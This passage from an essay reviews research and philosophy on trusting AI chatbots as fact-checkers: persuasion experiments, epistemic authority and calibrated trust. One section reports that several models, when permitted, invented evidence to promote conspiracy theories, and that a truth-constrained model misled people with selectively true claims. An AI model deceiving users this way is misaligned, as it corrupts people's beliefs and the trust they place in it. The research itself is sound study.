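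He and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of DeVerna and colleagues because their chatbot could search the web and hold a live conversation, and because all their headlines were recent. The chatbots also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and all the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots could often repeat a verdict that human fact-checkers had already published. The models that had summaries of PolitiFact's articles could do the same. Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may also come from being asked again.

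The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines far from a participant's politics, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant from the participant. When participants could choose, 89% of liberals still picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

### Labels and probabilities

People on social media may see only a short label. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, another saw media-bias labels from the news service GroundNews, a third saw those labels reversed, and a fourth saw neither. The researchers also varied the number of likes and shares,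 which had no significant effect on ratings.

The paper's title overstates its result. Both ChatGPT's assessments and the GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings overall, and GroundNews raised them slightly more. ChatGPT's advantage was its similar effect across political groups, whereas the GroundNews labels were less persuasive to conservatives. The two are also hard to compare because a bias label describes a story's political leaning, not whether it is true.

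Participants rated headlines highest when ChatGPT had called them accurate and lowest when it had called them inaccurate. Some of that difference would probably have existed without the labels, since ChatGPT may have labeled as inaccurate the same headlines that people already found implausible. The analysis shows that the labels were persuasive, but it doesn't show whether they left people better informed, because it didn't compare people's ratings with whether the headlines were true.

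*Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* describes a laboratory experiment at Luiss University in Rome that compared people's answers with the truth. Manghi paid 76 participants for correctly judging short news items in three rounds, each with seven true items and three false ones. People had written the false items in the first round. ChatGPT wrote those in the second, but participants didn't know this. In the third round, participants also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each item was true. They didn't know that the AI was Grok or how accurate it was.

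The estimates didn't make people more accurate. People were right 82% of the time in the first round, 84% in the second and 80% in the third, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The share of answers that wrongly rejected a true item rose from 8% in the second round to 12% in the third, an increase that fell just short of significance.

Manghi models a reader who first judges an item by its content, leaning towards whatever suits her politics if the content is ambiguous. She then adjusts her belief according to the AI's estimate, and calls the item true if the result is above some threshold. A reader who fully trusts the AI uses every estimate, one who partly mistrusts it uses estimates like 5% or 95% but ignores those near the middle, and one who completely mistrusts it uses none. For example, if the content has made a partly mistrustful reader 70% sure that an item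 is true, an estimate of 50% leaves her at 70%.

Participants' error rate was 26 percentage points higher when the AI's estimate was between 35% and 65% than when it was outside that range. The gap fell to 16 points, and was no longer clearly significant, once Manghi controlled for the topic and other features of the items. He interprets this as partial mistrust, but an estimate near 50% is of little use even to someone who trusts the AI completely. Items that were hard for Grok were probably also hard for people.

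People's errors were also more closely tied to their politics in the third round. In the first round, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to get an item wrong if their politics favoured the wrong answer as strongly as possible than if the item was politically neutral. In the third round, the difference was about 15 points. This may mean people used the AI's estimates selectively. But everyone did the rounds in the same order, with different news in each, so the AI may not have caused the change.

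### Arguments against conspiracy theories

A chatbot can address people's particular reasons for a belief, whereas a probability gives them no reason to change their minds. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. The effect was still present two months later.

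Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out which part of the conversation was responsible. They recruited Americans online and analysed results for 2,193 who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI model condensed this into a statement. The participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely the statement was to be true, discussed it with a chatbot and then rated it again. In the first of two experiments, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

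| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|
| The AI argues against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI does this in about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

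Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the original. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. The other changes may have mattered a little, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the size of the original effect. Removing facts and reasoning also removed most of the citations to sources and experts, so the result doesn't show whether facts, reasoning or citations convinced people.

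In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, participants' belief in their theories fell by 14.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Among participants who at first thought their theory was probably true, 23% ended up thinking it was probably false, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

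The arguments seem to matter more than the idea that a machine is making them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the conversations worked about as well when people believed they were talking to a human expert. If people had changed their minds mainly because they thought a machine would be impartial, as the machine heuristic predicts, the conversations would probably have worked less well in that case.

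The conversation still lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more. The researchers combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale beforehand. For each extra point of trust, the conversation lowered belief by about 2.1 points more. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, it lowered belief by 10.7 points. People who trust AI may differ in other ways, so trust isn't necessarily what made them easier to persuade.

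### Persuading people of falsehoods

In these experiments the AI argued against theories that were mostly false, so persuading people usually made their beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) separated persuasion from accuracy in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. An AI fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

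With its normal safeguards, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against the theory, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowering belief by 12.9 when it argued against it. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants thought the arguments for the theory were stronger than those against. Their trust in AI also rose more after the conversations that misled them.

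When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, it was less effective at promoting the theories but still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, compared with a drop of 11.0 points when it argued against them. Sometimes it argued against a theory it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true statements that pointed to a false conclusion, so checking each sentence would not always have protected them.

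The researchers then tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when they promoted the theories. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. A dishonest operator could use a chatbot this way, but the tests did not measure how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions. An immediate correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

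In all four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued, while frequent users shifted theirs less. Higher trust therefore helps or harms people depending on whether the AI is right. AI seems to persuade people through facts and reasoning, but they can't easily tell real facts from invented ones during a conversation.

### A friendly tone

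In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question, which it always answered incorrectly. One of the wrong answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar found that this style weakened the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines can't make nuanced judgements.

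Some participants could check whether evidence supported the answer. The assistant showed them a small warning icon, a button they had to click to continue, or an optional button. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had a choice did so. People who chose to click may already have been suspicious. Because every answer was wrong, the experiment also can't show whether the buttons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

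Warnings and buttons are meant to make people judge answers for themselves, but regular help from AI may make that harder. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real. Discussing them with an AI improved accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week, people's unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small, and harder items in the final week could explain some of the decline.

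### People who distrust the media

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether people who distrust the media respond differently to AI. In May 2023, Horne showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false. In four groups, the false posts carried a warning attributed to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. The fifth group, a control, saw no warnings.

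All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts, and the AI warning lowered it slightly more than the others. This advantage came from people with little trust in news organisations. The AI warning worked no better than the rest among people with high trust in them.

AI has an advantage among people who distrust the media partly because they responded less than trusting people to warnings from fact-checkers, other users and the platform. It doesn't mean that they respond to AI more than other people do. Distrust of the media seems to make human checkers less persuasive without doing the same to AI. This is a limited form of substitution, because these people accepted a judgement from AI that they would have been less likely to accept from a fact-checker, but they didn't seek it out.

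Other experiments fit this interpretation, though they measured politics or belief in conspiracy theories instead of distrust of the media. In the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, ChatGPT's labels worked about equally well across political groups. In both experiments in *Just the Facts*, people who believed a conspiracy theory trusted AI about as much as those who didn't name one. If distrust of official accounts made people trust AI much less, the believers should have trusted it less than the others did. However, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them.

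Horne's results concern only persuasion. All his warnings were correct, so the experiment can't show whether distrustful people would have followed wrong ones as readily. It also used written posts with still pictures, not video. Gemini was right about 55% of the time on the hardest crisis videos. If people reacted to verdicts on video as He and colleagues' participants did to verdicts on headlines, a checker with that accuracy would raise trust in genuine clips by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. In that case, someone who believes a chatbot because she no longer trusts journalists would gain very little from asking it about a new clip.

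## When it is rational to depend on an AI for facts

Someone who changes her mind because of a chatbot's answer usually hasn't looked into the matter herself. People trust doctors and mechanics in the same way, often with good reason. Whether she has good reason to trust the chatbot depends on where its answer comes from and how often such answers are right.

### Thinking for oneself

In *There is no oracle*, Henderson urges readers to use their own reason to the full and refuse machines that offer to reason for them. Kant likewise made thinking for oneself one of his three basic rules for avoiding error.

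Hardwig calls looking into everything one believes a romantic ideal that leads to worse beliefs in practice. Nobody has the time, training and talent to do it, so a person who insisted on it would end up with crude and untested opinions. Hardwig concludes that it can be irrational to think for oneself where experts exist. A patient, for example, shouldn't diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness.

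A layman may still raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. He may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. Hardwig lets him refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and he can't tell which is best, he should suspend belief if he can.

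Hardwig uses "expert" to mean someone who has carried out a sustained inquiry, whether or not her conclusion is true. A chatbot asked about the causes of lung cancer can pass on the results of many such inquiries. But an hour after the minister's clip appears, perhaps nobody has examined it. If so, the chatbot's verdict isn't based on any expert's inquiry, and Hardwig's argument gives the viewer no reason to defer to it.

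### How far to defer

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends a strong form of deference. If someone is an epistemic authority for me, her belief about something replaces my own reasons for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them. Zagzebski calls this pre-emption and adapts it from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On this view, I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself.

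Her main argument for pre-emption, also from Raz, is that people who second-guess a better judge do worse overall. Suppose an AI checker judges 80% of clips correctly, a viewer judges 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 44% of clips, and the checker is right in about 73% of those disagreements. If the viewer always follows the checker, she is right 80% of the time. If she goes with her own judgment in half of the disagreements, she is right only 70% of the time.

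But her own judgement is still useful. The checker is right 86% of the time when she agrees with it and 73% of the time when she disagrees. She should follow its verdict in both cases, but with more confidence when she agrees. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) makes a related objection, that pre-emption gives problematic results when a person and an authority already share a belief. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that people should neither always replace their reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together.

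Zagzebski also discusses an objection by the philosopher Arnon Keren. An investor has to sell a share or keep it, but a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement, which might be better in some disagreements. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, in which case people who rely on the authority should do the same. This works only if the authority admits when the evidence is inconclusive, which Grok often failed to do when people asked about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport.

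Few people seem to defer this completely. Full pre-emption would mean a weight of advice of 1, but the students in Osaka gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver. She thinks a person's authority is stronger, because it involves trust between that person and the people they intentionally help. An AI advisor could have at least the navigation system's kind of authority on questions where the user does better by following it than by trying to answer alone.

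Other philosophers require more. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice. If language models have no beliefs, they can't know or understand anything, so they can't be authorities. Rico Hauswald answers this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that Hauswald thinks people relate to language models much as novices relate to experts. That leaves three options: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority.

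Hauswald instead defines deferring to a model as treating its output as a sign of the truth that is strong enough for the user to adopt the belief it suggests. The output is a suitable sign if it is reliably related to what is true.

Mizrahi raises two objections. One is that language models are "bullshit machines". In philosophy, bullshit is talk produced without regard for whether it is true. The other is that models can't take responsibility for their outputs. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with a paper called *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

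The question in Hauswald's title is a good one. We distrust people who don't care about the truth because they tend to get things wrong. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, but we can test it and find that it is accurate. If a model's answers on some subject are usually right, its indifference is no reason to ignore them. But the model needs to be tested on each kind of question, because it has nothing like a conscience to keep it from making up an answer when it has no evidence.

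Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) take a middle position. Their paper *Experts or Authorities?* denies that AI systems can be experts but, according to a University of Zurich summary (IBME's *New Publication*), allows them weak authority in certain contexts. For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, the label matters less than whether the AI has an advantage in knowledge over them. *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, by Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues, requires an authority's advantage to be real as well as perceived, and it includes technologies among the possible authorities. A persuasive chatbot that is often wrong would fail this test.

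### Who answers for a mistake

Mizrahi's objection about responsibility belongs to a wider debate about whether people can trust AI or only rely on it. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a widely held view that scientists who depend on work they can't inspect need to trust one another. This kind of trust is possible only between agents whom others can hold accountable, which creates a problem when part of the work comes from an AI that nobody fully understands. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that people can trust science based on AI without full transparency.

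Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that what a machine appears to assert can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes judging language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness.

Even if people can trust only agents who answer for their mistakes, they can still rationally rely on a chatbot, as they can on a thermometer. Sparrow et al. therefore seem to ask too much. If a chatbot has a long record of correct answers about train times, a traveller has good reason to believe its next one, even if nobody accepts responsibility for it.

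Responsibility still matters because, like Rini's backstop, it gives people a reason to be careful. A newspaper that misidentifies a man in a riot may have to print a correction and pay him damages. If a chatbot makes the same mistake in a private conversation, usually only the user sees it, and the chatbot's maker may never find out. Because this incentive is much weaker for chatbots, the case for relying on one must depend more on evidence that it is accurate.

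### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig says little about how a layman can recognise an expert, and often describes trust in experts as blind. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that it needn't be. A novice who can't follow two experts' reasons may still have good grounds for thinking one has better reasons than the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

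A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can watch her debate. Goldman takes it as some sign of greater expertise if she answers every objection while her opponent never answers hers. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Chatbots make this kind of evidence much weaker, because they can write a fluent answer to almost any objection, on either side. GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them. The user can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise, such as whether a linked article is about the right video.

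Credentials work because examiners certify people who have mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The closest equivalent for AI is a published test. A doctor who passes a written exam can almost certainly read the label on a bottle, so nobody needs to test that separately. Models have a less familiar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and one that reasons well about text may still misread a picture. A test result can also apply to a different version from the one people use. Grok, for example, agreed with fact-checkers less often on X than in the versions for software developers.

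Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Users have similar reason to be wary of a chatbot's answers about the company that made it or a competitor. The company probably has no stake in whether a fire was in Glasgow or Tel Aviv, whereas a partisan news site might. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than a financial interest, because a novice can't discover it by asking other members of the field. Chatbots might share a bias in this way if they were trained on much the same text.

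Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice in 2000 can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether an expert's prediction was right. Patients can also see whether a treatment worked without knowing why. Someone who keeps getting such answers right is unlikely to be just lucky, especially when there are thousands of possible answers.

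The main verdicts on a clip are real and fake, so a checker can more easily be right by luck. One that guessed at random between the two would get at least 8 out of 10 clips right about 5% of the time. Many disputed clips are never settled. When one is, people have usually investigated it, and a chatbot can repeat their findings. The chatbot's record on settled clips will therefore look better than its performance on new ones, unless the record uses answers saved from before the investigation.

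### What agreement between checkers proves

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. Suppose each chatbot is right on 80% of real clips and 80% of fakes, and the user starts out thinking a clip is equally likely to be real or fake. If the chatbots' mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of clips (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68% of clips, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). If they disagree, the clip is still equally likely to be real or fake.

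If B simply copies A, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so asking B adds nothing. Goldman gives a general proof of this using Bayes' rule. Adapted to the two checkers, it comes to this:

combined likelihood ratio = A's likelihood ratio × (chance that B agrees when A is right ÷ chance that B agrees when A is wrong)

A's ratio here is 4. An independent B agrees 80% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when A is wrong, so B's agreement multiplies the ratio by 4. If B copies A, it always agrees, so its agreement leaves the ratio unchanged. The table also includes cases where B copies A on some randomly chosen clips and judges the rest independently.

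| Share of clips on which B copies A | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 94% |
| 25% | 76% | 89% |
| 50% | 84% | 86% |
| 75% | 92% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

In this example, the checkers' agreement is weaker evidence when they agree more often. Adding more checkers who copy A wouldn't help. Three independent checkers who agreed would be right 98% of the time, but a hundred who all copied A would still be right only 80% of the time. Goldman compares copiers to followers of a guru who believe whatever he believes, and to people who all repeat the same rumour.

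A second source can be useful even if it takes the first into account. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The two experts may reach their conclusions separately, like two witnesses to a crime. Or one may examine the other's reasons, look for flaws and end up agreeing. A chatbot does something like the latter when it compares a newspaper's account with a map and the weather records, but not when it only summarises the account.

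Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copier can add something by choosing well whom to copy. If a user has never heard of a small local newspaper, and a chatbot that is good at judging sources relies on it, the chatbot's reliance is some evidence that the newspaper is reliable. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats the original source's reliability as known. Once the user knows how reliable the newspaper is, the chatbot's choice gives her no further evidence.

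Two chatbots from different companies may still depend on the same evidence. If both find the same PolitiFact article and repeat its verdict, the user has only one source, PolitiFact. If a broadcaster checks a clip by asking a chatbot, and the user then asks the same chatbot, its agreement with the broadcaster adds little evidence. Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings to only about half of the posts they both rated, so neither simply copies the other. They could still make the same mistake if both rely on the same false report.

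### What an AI inherits from its sources

When a chatbot tells someone what happened yesterday, its information usually comes from news reports, official statements or social media posts. If forged recordings make those sources less reliable, the chatbot becomes less reliable too. Keren and Zagzebski both hold that an authority can't give anyone a reason for a belief unless she has one herself. Similarly, a chatbot that has only an unreliable report to go on can't give a reliable answer by repeating it.

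Suppose that a chatbot bases each answer on one report, that a share *r* of reports is right, and that the chatbot passes on a report correctly with probability *t*. For yes-or-no questions, its accuracy is:

accuracy = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *t*)

A chatbot that relies on reports gives the right answer when it passes on a true report accurately, or when it garbles a false one and happens to be right. If it passes on 95% of reports accurately and 95% of reports are true, its accuracy is about 90%. If only 70% of reports are true, its accuracy falls to 68%, and better reading could raise that only to 70%.

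An AI can be more accurate than any one of its sources by comparing several. The next table shows how often a chatbot would be right if it read five reports without error and gave the majority answer.

| How often each report is right | Five independent reports | Five reports that repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 55% | 59% | 55% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |

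Comparing reports helps most when they are fairly reliable and independent. It does harm when most of them are wrong, which could happen if a propagandist fills many websites with a false story.

Whether a reader gains overall depends on how often her sources are wrong at the same time. Suppose she used to rely on one newspaper that was right 90% of the time. Forgery then lowers every newspaper's accuracy to 80%, and she starts using a chatbot that compares five of them and gives the majority answer. She will be right 94% of the time if the newspapers' errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if all five rely on the same clip. The chatbot makes up for the lost accuracy only if the newspapers share a source in fewer than about 30% of stories.

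Comparing sources should help more when an event has many separate witnesses and records, such as an earthquake in a large city or an election with observers from several parties. It should also help more with claims that older material can settle. For example, a chatbot that finds a 2020 copy of a video supposedly filmed yesterday can show that the caption is false, no matter how easy forgery has become since.

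Weak sources will matter more when everyone depends on one recording or one government's account. This is common in the first hours after an attack and in countries that keep reporters out. A clip from a private dinner with a minister is also hard to check, because the only other evidence may be the word of a few guests. In such cases an AI could help by examining the clip itself instead of relying on news reports, but the models tested on the hardest crisis videos did little better than guessing.

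Most people don't have time to read five newspapers' accounts of every story, so an AI that compares them can offer readers something new. It still needs someone to write the accounts. If two of the five newspapers closed, the AI's accuracy would fall from 94% to 90%, and with only one left it would be 80%. If people gave up newspapers because they preferred the AI's answers, the newspapers could lose the money they need to send reporters, and those answers could then get worse.

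### Trusting nothing

If recordings, news and AI can all be wrong, a sceptic may decide to trust none of them. This would protect her from some false beliefs, but she would also give up many true ones. Zagzebski cites William James's point that people have to weigh the value of believing truths against the harm of believing falsehoods. Someone who hates being wrong can reasonably suspend judgement more often.

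To put James's point in numbers, suppose a false belief is *k* times as bad as a true one is good, and suspending judgement is worth nothing either way. Believing a claim is then worthwhile if its probability is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). For someone who thinks a false belief is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. She should suspend judgement on the minister's clip while its probability is 50%, but believe it once a careful outlet has raised that probability to 95%. To suspend judgement even at 95%, she would have to think a false belief more than 19 times as bad. That might be sensible before convicting someone of a crime, but it would leave her with hardly any opinions about the news.

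The sceptic also trusts her own eyes and reasoning, although she can't test them without using them. Zagzebski argues that everyone has to start from self-trust, and that a consistent person will extend some of it to others, because other people have similar abilities. She admits that this doesn't refute radical scepticism, but argues that it makes self-trust the more rational response. Most people who say they trust nothing aren't radical sceptics, though. They still decide whom to vote for and which videos to forward, and if they ignore every outside source, they have to rely on their own impressions. For silent clips of everyday scenes, such impressions were right about 62.5% of the time.

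### Beating the average person

An enthusiast might say AI doesn't need to be very reliable, as long as it's more accurate than the average person. Hardwig gives this some support, since he thinks even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's. Zagzebski's test also seems to require only that people do better by following the AI than by working things out for themselves.

People rarely have to choose between a chatbot and their own unaided judgement. A chatbot that is right about 70% of clips beats the average viewer, but a viewer could do much better by waiting for a careful outlet's report. The chatbot is worth following only if it beats the best source she could reasonably consult in the time she has. Someone may also know more than the average viewer, for example because she attended the event in the clip.

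Goldman argues that an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, not just fewer false beliefs than most people. Even human experts may not always pass this test. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. On questions where this holds, an AI that only matches the experts would not be much more reliable than a novice.

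An AI that is more accurate than each person in a group can still leave the group worse informed. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a clip correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the verdict of one AI that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that debate among many human intermediaries serves the public better than treating AI as a superior intermediary.

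Real crowds do worse than 98%, because people see the same misleading posts and copy their friends. If they already share most of their mistakes, following the AI could make them more accurate. They would keep more of the benefit of combining many judgments if they made up their minds before asking the AI, or if they asked several AIs that didn't depend on the same sources.

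## What calibrated trust in an AI advisor requires

People who use an AI advisor still have to decide how far to believe each answer. Their trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how reliable the advisor is on the kind of question at hand. Much of the thinking about calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews. In one of its examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the crew's mistake misuse and the operators' mistake disuse.

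Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They also require resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust. A person who rates their trust in every chatbot at about six out of ten has poor resolution if one is right 60% of the time and another 95%. Specificity means that trust should attach to a particular function and moment. A user might trust a chatbot to summarise a court ruling but not to recognise where a fire was filmed, and might trust its account of an attack less an hour afterwards than two days later.

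Average trust is therefore the wrong target. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of settled facts and 55% of new clips, and a user who asks about both equally often trusts every answer at 75%. Her average trust matches the chatbot's average accuracy, but she trusts it too little on settled facts and too much on new clips. Averages across people can mislead in the same way. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether that is too many or too few.

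Being warier of automation doesn't necessarily help people catch its failures. Lee and See describe a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%.

### Switching and holding firm

To see whether people rely on AI at the right moments, researchers need to know what they would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They leave out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because these can't show whether the person relied on it. They then calculate two measures:

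relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Scoring 1 on both would require knowing exactly when the AI was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues think is unlikely in practice because some errors have no pattern to spot.

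The researchers tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right about 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose a set on which it was right half the time, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, while the other also saw the words that had influenced each verdict highlighted in the review.

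| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), so they seem to have mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighted words, they switched 38.9% of the time when the AI was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, so the highlighting may have helped them tell the difference. The evidence is weak, since the rise in correct switching was only just significant. Average trust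 was almost the same in both groups, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change.

The researchers count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, and neither group achieved this. That standard is too strict for some uses. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its errors are random, a user should follow it, as Schemmer and colleagues themselves point out. She would then only match the AI's accuracy, so she would fail their test.

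### The same checker with few fakes and with many

Suppose an AI checker catches 90% of fakes and passes 80% of genuine clips. The chance that a "fake" or "genuine" verdict is right also depends on how many of the clips are fake, so a user who assumes it is 80% or 90% may be wrong.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips are fake. The checker labels 180 of them as fake, but it also labels 160 of the 800 genuine clips as fake. Only 180 of its 340 "fake" verdicts are right, or about 53%. It labels the other 640 genuine clips and 20 fakes as genuine, so about 97% of its "genuine" verdicts are right. The table gives the results for other shares of fakes.

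| Share of clips that are fake | "Fake" verdicts that are right | "Genuine" verdicts that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 99% | 81% |
| 20% | 53% | 97% | 82% |
| 60% | 87% | 84% | 86% |

How much to trust a verdict therefore depends on what the verdict is and how common fakes are. When 20% of clips are fake, a user who has 82% confidence in every verdict has the right confidence on average, but she trusts "fake" verdicts far too much and "genuine" ones slightly too little. If she ignored every clip the checker labeled fake, she would lose nearly as many genuine clips as fakes.

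The likelihood ratios are the same in every row, so the user can apply them to her own starting odds. A "fake" verdict is 4.5 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip (90% ÷ 20%), and a "genuine" verdict is 8 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake (80% ÷ 10%).

The relevant figure is the share of fakes among the clips she asks about. If she asks only about clips that already look odd, that share is probably higher than in her feed as a whole. She can't know it exactly, but even a rough estimate helps. A "fake" verdict is much more likely to be right about an anonymous wartime clip than about a clip from an established broadcaster, so she should seek a second opinion when the AI calls a broadcaster's clip fake.

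### Why experience doesn't correct trust

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a clip from a distant war is real may never find out that the answer was wrong, whereas a driver whose navigation system sends her down a dead end learns of the mistake within minutes.

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they learn little about what it can do. High trust may lead people to check on the system less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the system sometimes fails.

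An AI checker's mistaken "fake" verdicts are probably its hardest errors to notice. Someone who shares a clip because a chatbot called it genuine may hear from friends if it turns out to be fake. But someone who is told a clip is fake usually drops it, and is unlikely to find out if it was genuine. When only 20% of clips are fake, "fake" verdicts are also more likely to be wrong than "genuine" ones.

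Even people who learn some of the answers don't learn many. Suppose a woman asks a checker about 50 clips in a year and eventually finds out the truth about five. If the checker is right 80% of the time, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right, so she could easily come to think it never fails.

She can learn little about the checker's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. If she is right about 60% of clips and her mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, a perfect checker will agree with her on about 30 clips out of 50. One that is right 80% of the time will agree on about 28, and one that guesses at random will agree on about 25.

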